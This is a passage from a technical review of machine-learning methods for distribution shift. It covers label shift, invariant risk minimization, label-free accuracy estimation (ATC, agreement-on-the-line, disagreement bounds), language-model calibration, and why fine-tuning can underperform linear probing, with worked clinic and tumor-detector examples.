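Missing data is harder to correct for when a missing value looks like a real one. In the clinic's quiet month, 10% of patients have flu, and 80% of those and 20% of the rest cough, so a patient without a cough has flu with probability 2.7%. If a new clinic fails to write down half of all coughs, those patients' records look the same as records of patients without a cough. The probability of flu given no recorded cough then rises to 6.9%, although neither the disease nor its symptoms have changed. Zhou and colleagues proved that when values go unrecorded completely at random, the best linear model from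 the source can do arbitrarily worse on the target than always predicting the average. They also proved that the best target predictor is identifiable even when the rates of missing data are not, and gave a simple formula for the correction for linear models. In the clinic example, recorded coughs fall from 26% of patients to 13%, so we can tell that the new clinic records half as many coughs as the old one without knowing what share the old one missed.

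### When every class changes a little

Relaxed label shift allows any change in the label proportions and a small change in the appearance of each class. Formally, some measure of distance between p(x|y) and q(x|y) must stay below a small ε for every class. This assumption is too weak to identify the exact label proportions, but it can limit the error in estimating them. In the clinic example, if neither the 80% nor the 10% flag rate moves by more than five points, the estimate of the sick share is off by at most about seven points, before sampling error. A small ε is hard to verify from finite samples, as Garg and colleagues note in *RLSbench*.

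Garg and colleagues therefore studied the question empirically in *RLSbench*, which uses 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including the tumor data from several hospitals and a task of predicting hospital readmission. The datasets come with natural changes in appearance, from which they formed 56 source–target pairs. They resampled the targets so that their label proportions differed from the source by varying amounts, which gave 560 pairs. They trained over 30,000 models with 13 domain adaptation methods, and chose settings using only held-out source data, since a real developer would have no target labels.

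When the label proportions stayed about the same, the methods often beat training only on the source data. When the proportions changed most severely, all the popular methods except one did worse than source-only training. The methods that did worse included adversarial alignment and self-training, in which a model labels the target data with its own predictions and then trains on those labels. Methods designed for this setting, including a version of adversarial alignment that reweights the classes, often did no better than source-only training.

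Garg and colleagues tested a fix that combines two known steps. During training, they sampled the source data so that every class was equally common, and did the same for the target data, using the model's predictions as labels. After training, they estimated the class proportions in the target data with the label-shift methods and adjusted the classifier's output to match. This raised accuracy by 2–10 points in many cases where the proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when they did not change.

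The label-shift estimates help even when their assumption is false, probably because a wrong estimate can still be closer to the truth than the training mix. The clinic's estimate of 21% is well short of 30%, but it is closer than the 10% in the training data. The estimates were also usually better when they came from an adapted classifier than from a source-only one, except on text.

No method was best everywhere. With the fix, a self-training method called FixMatch did best on images and an adversarial method did best on tables. On text, no adaptation method beat source-only training with adjusted output. These results were still substantially worse than those with the true target proportions. The changes in label proportions were simulated, so the size of the gains in a real hospital is uncertain.

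### Looking for features that stay the same

Sometimes a developer has no target data, only training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. If the shape of a tumor cell predicts cancer the same way in every hospital but the color of the stain does not, a classifier that has to be optimal in every hospital should use only the shape.

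Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), of Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department, showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that invariant risk minimization (IRM) often fails. They modeled each input as a mixture of invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the invariant classifier when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its optimal solution relies on environmental features.

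The reason is that there are fewer equations than unknowns. Let μ_e be the average of the environmental features for positive examples in environment e, and σ_e² their variance. A weighted combination of these features, with weights r of length one, has average r·μ_e and variance σ_e², and the best classifier weights it by 2(r·μ_e)/σ_e². This weight is the same in every environment if r satisfies one equation per environment. With three hospitals and 100 stain features, many choices of r work. Each gives a classifier that meets IRM's requirement and has a lower training loss than the truly invariant classifier, because it also uses information from the stain features.

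When the mixture is nonlinear, more environments don't reliably help. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that behaves like the invariant classifier on almost all training inputs and like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. IRM's penalty for this model is exponentially small in the number of environmental features. On a new environment far enough from the training ones, the model makes the same predictions as ordinary training on nearly every input. If the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is almost always wrong. The proof shows that such a solution exists and scores well, but doesn't show that training will find it. If the training environments cover the range of possible ones, ordinary training should work about as well as IRM. The results also apply to several similar objectives.

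*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), by Kamath, Tangella and colleagues at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, also showed that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances, even on simple problems modeled on those that motivated it. This version can generalize worse than ordinary training and is very sensitive to sampling noise.

Some researchers have tried to repair the objective instead of giving it up. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) introduces a replacement that had lower test loss on small tasks. On one test with colored digits, the loss was 0.73 for ordinary training, 0.47 for the better of two IRM versions, 0.29 for the better version of the replacement, and 0.24 for an ideal reference model. The other IRM version had a loss of 0.69 on all three classification tasks, the same as a model that always gives each of two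 classes a 50% chance. These toy problems are weak evidence about tumor images.

### Contrastive pretraining and self-training

Unlabeled data can also improve features. Contrastive pretraining makes two altered copies of an image, such as different crops, and trains the encoder to give them similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. It needs no labels, so it can use source and target images together. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023), Garg, Balakrishnan, Lipton, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether self-training adds anything after contrastive pretraining.

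On eight image benchmarks, average target accuracy was 48.9% for source-only training, 57.0% for self-training, 62.4% for contrastive pretraining and 67.6% for the last two combined. The gains varied widely. On satellite images, self-training alone raised accuracy only from 56.5% to 56.8%, while the combination reached 65.3%. When the labeled and unlabeled data came from the same distribution, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised the average only from 79.3% to 80.1%.

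Garg and colleagues studied why contrastive pretraining and self-training complement each other under shift by freezing each model's features and training new heads on them. A head trained on target labels measures how good the features could be at best. Contrastive pretraining raised this upper limit by about 14 points, while self-training barely changed it. A head trained on source labels measures how much of that potential carries over to the target, and self-training improved this substantially.

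They explained the pattern with a simplified model in which one feature predicts the label everywhere and another, spurious feature predicts it only in the source data. Ordinary training uses both. Self-training then reinforces whichever feature dominates the model's predictions on the target data. Accuracy falls to about chance if the spurious feature dominates and becomes nearly perfect if the reliable one does. Contrastive pretraining strengthens the reliable feature without eliminating the spurious one, which gives self-training a good enough start to remove the model's remaining dependence on the spurious feature.

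These experiments assumed that the label proportions were the same in source and target. The self-training step was FixMatch, which did worse than source-only training in *RLSbench* when the proportions changed severely. The combined method would therefore probably need the same rebalancing in a clinic where the share of sick patients had also changed.

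## Can unlabeled data show how accurate a model will be on a new distribution?

A hospital that installs a tumor detector trained elsewhere will soon have thousands of new tissue patches, but no labels for them. Doctors need to know how often the detector is right on these patches before they rely on it. Pathologists could estimate this by labeling a random sample. If they labeled 400 patches and the detector got 70% right, the standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points. But they would have to label a new sample whenever the stain, the scanner or the patients changed. Carnegie Mellon researchers have studied in several papers whether unlabeled data alone can give a good enough estimate.

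Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that unlabeled data cannot show how accurate a model will be on a new distribution without assumptions about the shift. Even perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if it also determines p(y|x) in the target, the probability of each label for each input. Knowing p(y|x) is enough to construct the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

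In the flu clinic's quiet month, 10% of patients have flu, and a classifier that uses only whether a patient coughs is most accurate if it always answers "no flu", which is right 90% of the time. Suppose half the patients at a new clinic cough. If flu has spread and its symptoms are unchanged (label shift), half the patients have flu and the classifier is 50% accurate. If the clinic attracts more people with coughs, but patients with and without coughs are as likely to have flu as before (covariate shift), about 17% have flu and the classifier is 83% accurate. The unlabeled records are the same in both cases, so they can't show which accuracy is correct.

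### Counting confident predictions

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, but neural networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which requires only that confidence roughly rank answers by how likely they are to be right.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on held-out source data. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) finds the confidence level that 90% of those source examples exceed, say 0.62. If 74% of the unlabeled target examples exceed 0.62, ATC estimates that the model is 74% accurate on the target data. The model will be wrong on some examples above the threshold and right on some below it, but the estimate is exact if these two groups are the same size. ATC assumes that the threshold that makes the groups equal in size on the source data also does so on the target data.

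The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. Garg and colleagues first calibrated every model on source data. This version of ATC measures confidence by the entropy of all the predicted probabilities. "Confidence drop" estimates accuracy by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. "Disagreement" estimates the error as the rate at which two separately trained copies of a model give different answers.

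| Shift | Average confidence | Confidence drop | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 17 classes of living things, same kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 17 classes of living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

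ATC had the lowest error in every row, and on several shifts it was about as precise as an estimate from a few hundred labeled examples. In the last row, the classes stay the same but contain kinds of animals absent from training, as when a model that learned "dog" from some breeds has to recognize others. ATC's error there was 11 points, which is too large for most decisions. On a similar test with 26 classes of nonliving things, its error was 18 points.

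Garg and colleagues also analyzed a simple case with one reliable feature and one spurious feature. ATC's estimate converges to the true accuracy when the spurious correlation is the only thing that changes, but it is too high when the reliable feature has a narrower range of values in the target distribution.

### Accuracy and agreement on a line

Another approach uses many models at once. In 2021, *Accuracy on the Line* reported that if one plots the ID accuracy of many different models against their OOD accuracy, the points often fall close to a straight line. The relationship holds across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. The line appears after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

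Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

When this holds, the model with the best ID accuracy is also the best choice for the new data. A developer who knows a and b can predict each model's OOD accuracy, but fitting a and b requires OOD labels.

Baek, Jiang, Raghunathan and Kolter (2022), in the Carnegie Mellon paper *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate accuracy on a new distribution from unlabeled data. They measured how often two neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. Whenever the networks' in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracies followed a line, the ID and OOD agreement of pairs of networks did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

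A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set, Baek and colleagues found a = 0.842 and b = −0.216 for accuracy, and a = 0.857 and b = −0.205 for agreement. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the accuracy line predicts 87.9% accuracy on the new images and the agreement line predicts 88.6%.

The full method, ALine-D, also uses how often the model being tested agrees with each of the others on the new data, and needs at least three models. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.3 on satellite images, against 1.2 and 1.5 for ATC. ATC was better on a re-creation of ImageNet (1.1 points against 2.1), but it was less reliable for models that did badly on the new data. ALine-D can also use snapshots of a single network during training instead of separately trained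 models, which gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on the ImageNet re-creation.

The method fails on the tumor data. Detectors with similar accuracy at the training hospitals had very different accuracies at the new one, and a linear fit explained only 26% of the variance in accuracy and 23% of the variance in agreement. ALine-D's estimates were off by 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for ATC. The relationship was also weak for wildlife camera photographs, where a linear fit explained 74% of the variance in accuracy and 42% of the variance in agreement. On those photographs, even average confidence gave a slightly better estimate than ALine-D.

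With this method, unlike ATC, a developer can plot agreement before trusting the estimate, and scattered points are a warning. But passing this check doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right. Two networks that see only patients' symptoms would agree equally often in both versions of the flu example, although their accuracy would differ. The match between the agreement and accuracy lines is a pattern found in the shifts researchers have tested, and it is specific to neural networks. For random forests and several other kinds of model, agreement can follow a line, but a different one from accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated, so the model that looks best on familiar data may be among the worst on new data.

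### An upper limit on the error

A hospital may care less about the best estimate of a model's accuracy than about the worst plausible case. ATC usually errs in the more dangerous direction, by overestimating accuracy. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) tested ATC on 11 image datasets and found that it predicted an error at least as high as the true one for only 30% of shifts. ATC and similar methods also overestimated accuracy by more as true accuracy fell.

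Rosenfeld and Garg's own method gives an upper bound. It trains a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. The disagreement discrepancy Δ is the rate of disagreement on the target minus the rate on the source. A model's disagreement with the true labels is its error, so its target error is exactly its source error plus its discrepancy with the true labels. The true labels are unknown, so the method uses the critic's discrepancy in their place. With n_S source examples and n_T target examples, the bound is

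target error ≤ source error + Δ + √((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the assumption below is true. For example, suppose a detector has a source error of 7%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source patches and 28% of target patches. Then Δ is 25 points. With 10,000 patches from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 3.4 points, so the target error is at most about 35%.

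The bound assumes that the model's discrepancy with the true labels is no larger than its discrepancy with the critic. Apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so the bound is only as reliable as the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the assumption is reasonable because nobody chose the true labels to make the model fail, whereas the critic is trained to do that. The critic is a linear classifier on the network's features or output scores, so the argument also depends on those features being good enough for a simple rule to approximate the true labels on new data.

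The bound held for 99% of shifts but was loose, differing from the true error by 15 points on average, compared with 6.7 for ATC. Dropping the sampling term reduced the gap to 8.3 points, but the bound then held for only 76% of shifts. The assumption is least plausible after domain-adversarial training, because aligned features make it hard for any critic to behave differently on source and target. For models trained that way, the bound held for 75% of shifts.

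The result also depends on how well the critic is trained. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), a training loss that approximates disagreement poorly can produce a weak critic that underestimates Δ. The bound then looks tight but may be false.

### Adapting the model during use

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using the unlabeled data it receives. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale features using averages and variances stored during training. A simple form recomputes these statistics from each new batch. Another method, TENT, also adjusts the weights of those layers to make the model's predictions more confident. Without labels, a developer can't easily tell whether such an update has helped, and the results can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

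Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, reported that adaptation also made accuracy easier to predict. On the tumor data, adapting with TENT reduced their models' average error from 34% to 14%. The R² of the accuracy line rose from 0.33 to 0.97, and that of the agreement line from 0.15 to 0.97. The average error of ALine-D's estimates fell from 13.5 points to 2.3, making them about as precise as estimates from 400 labeled patches.

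The probable reason comes from a simple model in *Accuracy on the Line*. Suppose two classes have normally distributed features with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ)). If a shift multiplies the means by α and the covariance by γ², the quantity inside Φ is multiplied by α/γ for every classifier, so the accuracies, transformed by Φ⁻¹, fall on a line with slope α/γ. If the means change direction, or the covariance changes shape, this no longer holds. Kim and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on images with added noise. After TENT, the average cosine similarity between the source and target class means, which is 1 when they point the same way, rose from 0.69 to 0.99, and that between the covariances rose from 0.75 to 0.97. The simple model predicted a slope of 0.75, and the measured slope was 0.78.

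Adaptation can make out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy predictable without making it high. On ImageNet photographs with one kind of noise, OOD accuracy after adaptation had a strong linear relationship with in-distribution accuracy but was still about 40 points lower.

Kim and colleagues used the lines to choose among adapted models without labels. Models adapted by one method with different settings fell on one line, so the researchers picked the setting with the best ID accuracy. On the tumor data, their choice was on average within 0.6 points of the best available, while two other label-free selection methods missed by 8.0 and 23.5 points. Their approach did worse when choosing a learning rate on corrupted ImageNet images, missing by 9.7 points, because models adapted with very small learning rates fell off the line. They also used ALine to estimate the accuracy of each adaptation method's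 chosen model, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images these estimates ranked five methods in the correct order.

The approach needs some labeled source data, though 5% of the original amount worked nearly as well as all of it. It also works less consistently in networks without batch normalization, such as the transformers behind modern language models.

### Language models

Deployed language models face distribution shift too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that prompts differ significantly across time, user groups and places. Few studies seem to have tested ATC and agreement-on-the-line directly on current chat models.

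*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), from Carnegie Mellon, fine-tuned two small, older language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, many times. Runs that started from the same pretrained weights tended to make the same mistakes on new data, so they still agreed with each other when accuracy fell. Shuffling the training data or using different subsets of it didn't solve this, but starting each run with a different random head did. On a question-answering test that moved from Wikipedia to Reddit text, random heads cut the relative error of the accuracy estimates from 9.6% with shuffling to 3.5%. Chat models that write free text have no new head to randomize, so this method doesn't directly apply to them.

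Confidence is a mixed signal of accuracy in larger models. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025), by a mostly Carnegie Mellon team, tested GPT-4o and three other models on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, such as estimating a person's characteristics from survey answers. The spread of a model's predictions on unlabeled data strongly indicated how well it would do on a task, while the model's rating of its own skill was comparatively unreliable. The predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated and often consistently too high or too low. More extreme predictions were usually more accurate, as ATC requires, but this relationship was weakest on tasks where the model did badly, which is where a warning would be most useful.

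Later work also suggests that a threshold fitted on one kind of question, as in ATC, probably wouldn't work reliably on another. ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang's *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence on 200 private questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a calibrated random guesser. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method based on the probabilities a model gives to its own tokens was well calibrated on familiar data, but it did worse than the raw probabilities when the type of math problem changed.

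Comparing models with one another looks more promising. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) pooled many models' judgments about whether they could answer a question. In every comparison but one, which was nearly a tie, the pooled judgment predicted a model's correctness better than that model's own confidence over 20 attempts. The paper didn't test this under distribution shift, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise under shift even when the shared answers are consistently wrong.

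## Why can a fine-tuned model do worse on unfamiliar data than a frozen one?

Developers usually build a tumor detector from a network that somebody else pretrained on a large and varied collection of images. Linear probing keeps that network frozen and trains only a new head, while fine-tuning changes all the weights. Because fine-tuning can adjust the features to the task, it usually gives higher accuracy than linear probing on data like the fine-tuning data. But in 2022 experiments at Stanford, Kumar and colleagues found that it often gives lower accuracy on unfamiliar data.

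They compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they started from a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, which trains a model to match images with their captions. For everything else they used a ResNet-50, an older kind of image network. The ResNet-50 for the sketches was also pretrained with CLIP. The others had contrastive pretraining on unlabeled images, from satellites for the satellite task and from ImageNet for the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent on the unfamiliar test data.

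| Fine-tuning data | Unfamiliar test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of the test set | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, photographs from another collection | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Living-17, 17 classes of animals | Other kinds of animal in the same classes | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Entity-30, 30 broad classes | Other kinds of thing in the same classes | 60.7 | 63.2 |
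| DomainNet, sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| FMoW, satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the test set | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and the like | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because they fooled earlier models | 27.8 | 45.7 |

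On average, fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy in-distribution (ID), compared with 83% for linear probing, but only 59% out-of-distribution (OOD), compared with 66%. Linear probing did better OOD on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, are datasets designed to replicate the originals as closely as possible. The gap was largest for models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, where fine-tuning reached 55% and linear probing 87%.

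Fine-tuned models still did far better than models without pretraining. On the unfamiliar animals in Living-17, a fine-tuned network reached 78% accuracy, while one trained from scratch reached 58%. Fine-tuning loses part of the benefit that pretraining provided.

The result is also an exception to the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*, where models with higher ID accuracy usually had higher OOD accuracy too. Here the method with lower ID accuracy had higher OOD accuracy, so a developer who chose between the two by ID accuracy would usually have picked the one that did worse on unfamiliar data.

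### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explained the loss with a network simple enough to analyze exactly. It has two layers and no nonlinear steps:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The matrix B turns an input x with d coordinates into k features, and the head v combines the features into one number. The correct answer is y = v*ᵀB*x, where B* and v* are the ideal features and head. Pretraining produces features B₀ close to B*, as one might expect if the pretraining data covered both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

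The fine-tuning examples cover only some directions in the space of inputs. An input lies in a covered direction if it is a weighted sum of fine-tuning examples. For example, the inputs might have 10,000 coordinates and the model 100 features, while the examples cover 5,000 directions. Many models then fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, and the one that training finds depends on where it starts and the path it takes. Kumar and colleagues studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the loss of accuracy in their model isn't caused by too high a learning rate.

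Let X be the matrix with one fine-tuning input per row, and Y the list of correct answers. The loss is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient with respect to the features is

∇_B loss = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

If an input u is perpendicular to every fine-tuning input, then Xu = 0, and multiplying the gradient by u gives zero for any v and B. The features of u, which are Bu, therefore never change during fine-tuning. The features of inputs in the covered directions do change, and the head adapts to them. When an unfamiliar input arrives, the adapted head is applied to unchanged features. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

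The effect appears with only two input coordinates and one feature. Suppose the correct answer is y = x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained feature is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so B is the row (b₁, b₂) ≈ (0.71, 0.71). With this feature, a head of v = √2 ≈ 1.41 gives the right answer for every input. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with y = 1, and the head starts at v = 0.

Linear probing changes only the head. The training input's feature is 0.71, so the head must be 1.41 for the model to output 1. The model's weights on the two coordinates are then 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1), which is the correct rule.

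Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ but not b₂, since the second coordinate of the training input is zero. The loss is (vb₁ − 1)², and gradient flow gives

dv/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)b₁ and db₁/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)v

Multiplying the first equation by 2v and the second by 2b₁ makes their right-hand sides equal, so v² and b₁² grow at the same rate and v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1/2. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, and the only positive solution is v ≈ 0.88 and b₁ ≈ 1.13. The weights on the two coordinates are then (0.88 × 1.13, 0.88 × 0.71) ≈ (1, 0.62). The model fits its training example exactly, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 0.62 instead of 1, an error of 0.38.

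Fine-tuning fitted the training example partly by enlarging the feature, so the head reached 0.88 instead of 1.41. This head works for the enlarged feature but is too small for the original one.

The distortion would disappear if, for example, the training input were (1, 1), which points in the same direction as the pretrained feature. Fine-tuning would then only rescale the feature and would learn the same rule as linear probing. Such exact alignment is unlikely when the data or the pretraining involves any randomness.

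### How large the error must be

For the general linear model, Kumar and colleagues proved a lower bound on the OOD error of fine-tuning. If the conditions below hold, then at every moment of training

√(OOD error) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖)/(1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

Here w* = B*ᵀv* is the correct rule, written as weights on the input's coordinates, and k is the number of features. The other symbols measure how hard the case is:

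- φ measures how badly placed the starting head is, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|, where v₀ is the starting head. A random or zero head usually makes it large.
- θ is the largest angle between the directions that the pretrained features use and the directions that the fine-tuning data miss. The bound needs cos θ to be above zero, so every feature must also respond to some inputs outside the fine-tuning data.
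- σ_min(Σ) is large when the unfamiliar inputs vary strongly in every direction.
- ε is the distance between the pretrained features and the ideal ones.

In the example, ε = 0, φ = 2, cos θ = 0.71 and ‖w*‖ = 1.41. If the unfamiliar inputs vary equally in both directions, so that Σ is the identity matrix, the bound is 0.24 and the actual value is 0.38. The proof drops constant factors, so the formula is more useful for showing what makes the error grow than as an exact lower bound.

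The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't help. The features don't change outside the directions the training data covers, so the model can be right there only if the head reaches its ideal value. But the head and the features change together, and by the time the head reached that value, the features of familiar inputs would have changed too much for the model to fit them. In the example, the head would have to reach 1.41. The conserved quantity would then put b₁ at 1.58, and the model would output 2.24 on its own training example, where the correct output is 1. In actual training, the head rises only from 0 to 0.88, so the output for (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.62, and stopping earlier would leave a larger error.

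Kumar and colleagues tested this prediction by giving fine-tuning an unrealistic advantage. They chose its stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the unfamiliar test data, and tuned linear probing the same way. Fine-tuning's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3%, still below linear probing's 67.1%. The order changed only on the satellite images, where fine-tuning reached 40.2% and linear probing 37.1%.

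They also proved that the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's approaches zero as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones. Fine-tuning has the lower ID error when the features are imperfect, because a frozen model can't correct them.

The bound gets weaker as ε grows and the features get worse, because errors from pretraining and fine-tuning can cancel. If the pretrained feature in the example were (0.8, 0.6), which gives too little weight to the second coordinate, linear probing would learn (1, 0.75) and fine-tuning (1, 0.51), so fine-tuning would do worse on the input (0, 1). If the feature were (0.6, 0.8), which gives too much weight to the second coordinate, linear probing would learn (1, 1.33) and fine-tuning (1, 0.73), so fine-tuning would be slightly closer to the truth.

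### Fitting the head first

In this theory, the difference comes only from the starting head, which suggests a simple remedy. LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning) trains a head on the frozen features, then fine-tunes the whole network from there. In the worked example, linear probing sets the head to 1.41. The model then fits its training example exactly, so the error and the gradient for every weight are zero. Fine-tuning therefore changes nothing, and the model keeps the correct rule (1, 1).

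Kumar and colleagues proved that the same happens in the linear model whenever the pretrained features are perfect, but linear probing alone would do as well then. With imperfect features, a head can't fit all the fine-tuning data exactly, so the fine-tuning stage has something to improve. Kumar and colleagues couldn't prove an upper bound on the error of LP-FT in this case, so the argument for using it in practice rests on experiments.

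LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy in-distribution, about 1 point higher than full fine-tuning, and 68.9% out-of-distribution, about 10 points higher. On the STL photographs it reached 90.7%, against 82.4% for fine-tuning and 85.1% for linear probing. It matched or beat both other methods on all ten shifts, allowing for variation between runs. On familiar data it did worse than fine-tuning only on the satellite images (51.8% against 56.5%), perhaps because the pretrained features were poor for that task.

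LP-FT was more accurate than fine-tuning on unfamiliar data even when their ID accuracy was the same. Kumar and colleagues compared earlier checkpoints of the two models trained on CIFAR-10, when both had an ID accuracy of 97.2%. On STL, LP-FT was 90.2% accurate and fine-tuning 81.8%. LP-FT also takes little extra computation, because training a head on frozen features is quick. On ImageNet, they halved the length of each stage so that the total computation matched that of fine-tuning.

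LP-FT doesn't always beat linear probing on unfamiliar data. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with a CLIP vision transformer, OOD accuracy was 87.6% for linear probing, 86.1% for LP-FT and 81.5% for fine-tuning. Others had already used LP-FT to improve ordinary accuracy. Kumar and colleagues connected it to distribution shift and offered a reason why it works.

To check that explanation, the Stanford group measured the distance between each image's features before and after training. The table gives the average distance for familiar images, multiplied by 100.

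| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.23 | 0.07 |
| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 0.03 |
| Living-17 | 1.88 | 0.11 |
| DomainNet | 207.6 | 0.19 |
| FMoW | 4.87 | 0.57 |

Starting with a fitted head keeps the features near their pretrained values. Kumar and colleagues summarize the reduction in feature change as 10- to 100-fold, though it was about ninefold for the satellite images and about a thousandfold for the sketches.

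The evidence is weaker for the other half of the theory, that features of familiar images should move more than those of unfamiliar images. They did in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was ordinary fine-tuning on the satellite images, where the features moved 4.87 for North America and 5.62 for Africa and Europe. The differences in the other nine were modest, such as 1.88 for familiar animals and 1.67 for unfamiliar ones on Living-17. In the linear model, the features of inputs perpendicular to the training data do not move at all. The contrast is much smaller for real images, evidently because the unfamiliar ones share a lot with the fine-tuning images. The success of LP-FT is stronger evidence that the starting head matters, although it doesn't show that the mismatch between moved and unmoved features is the mechanism.

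### When the theory does not apply

Kumar and colleagues claim an advantage for linear probing only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. They tested the first condition on Living-17 by replacing the pretrained network with one that was 10 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet, trained with an earlier version of the same contrastive method. Fine-tuning then beat linear probing on both familiar animals (96% against 92%) and unfamiliar ones (71% against 66%). They tested the second condition on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the shifts are small, and fine-tuning also did better there.

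Whether features are good depends on the task. In microscope images of tissue, for example, general pretraining can leave the wrong features dominant. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examined large image models pretrained on tissue slides. In one of them, the features of lymph-node patches grouped by medical center, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.46 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match), but not by whether the patch contained metastasis (0.00). After fine-tuning, the features grouped by biological class, with an index of 0.67. Every model tested improved its overall rank for robustness and performance, with no tradeoff between the two. This fine-tuning was designed to make the models robust to differences between hospitals, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when a hospital fine-tunes on its own slides alone. But they fit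 the condition in the theory, since a tumor detector shouldn't preserve features that mostly identify the hospital.

The proofs cover linear networks trained on squared error with gradient flow. Kumar and colleagues list nonlinear networks, different learning rates for different layers, and explicit penalties on changing the weights as open problems. Their bound shows only that fine-tuning makes errors in some directions outside the fine-tuning data, but they conjecture that it makes errors in all of them.

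### Extensions to transformers

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to transformers. They used the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network's training by a linear model around its starting weights. For an input x, the change in the features after a short period of fine-tuning is

Δφ(x) = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀδᵢ

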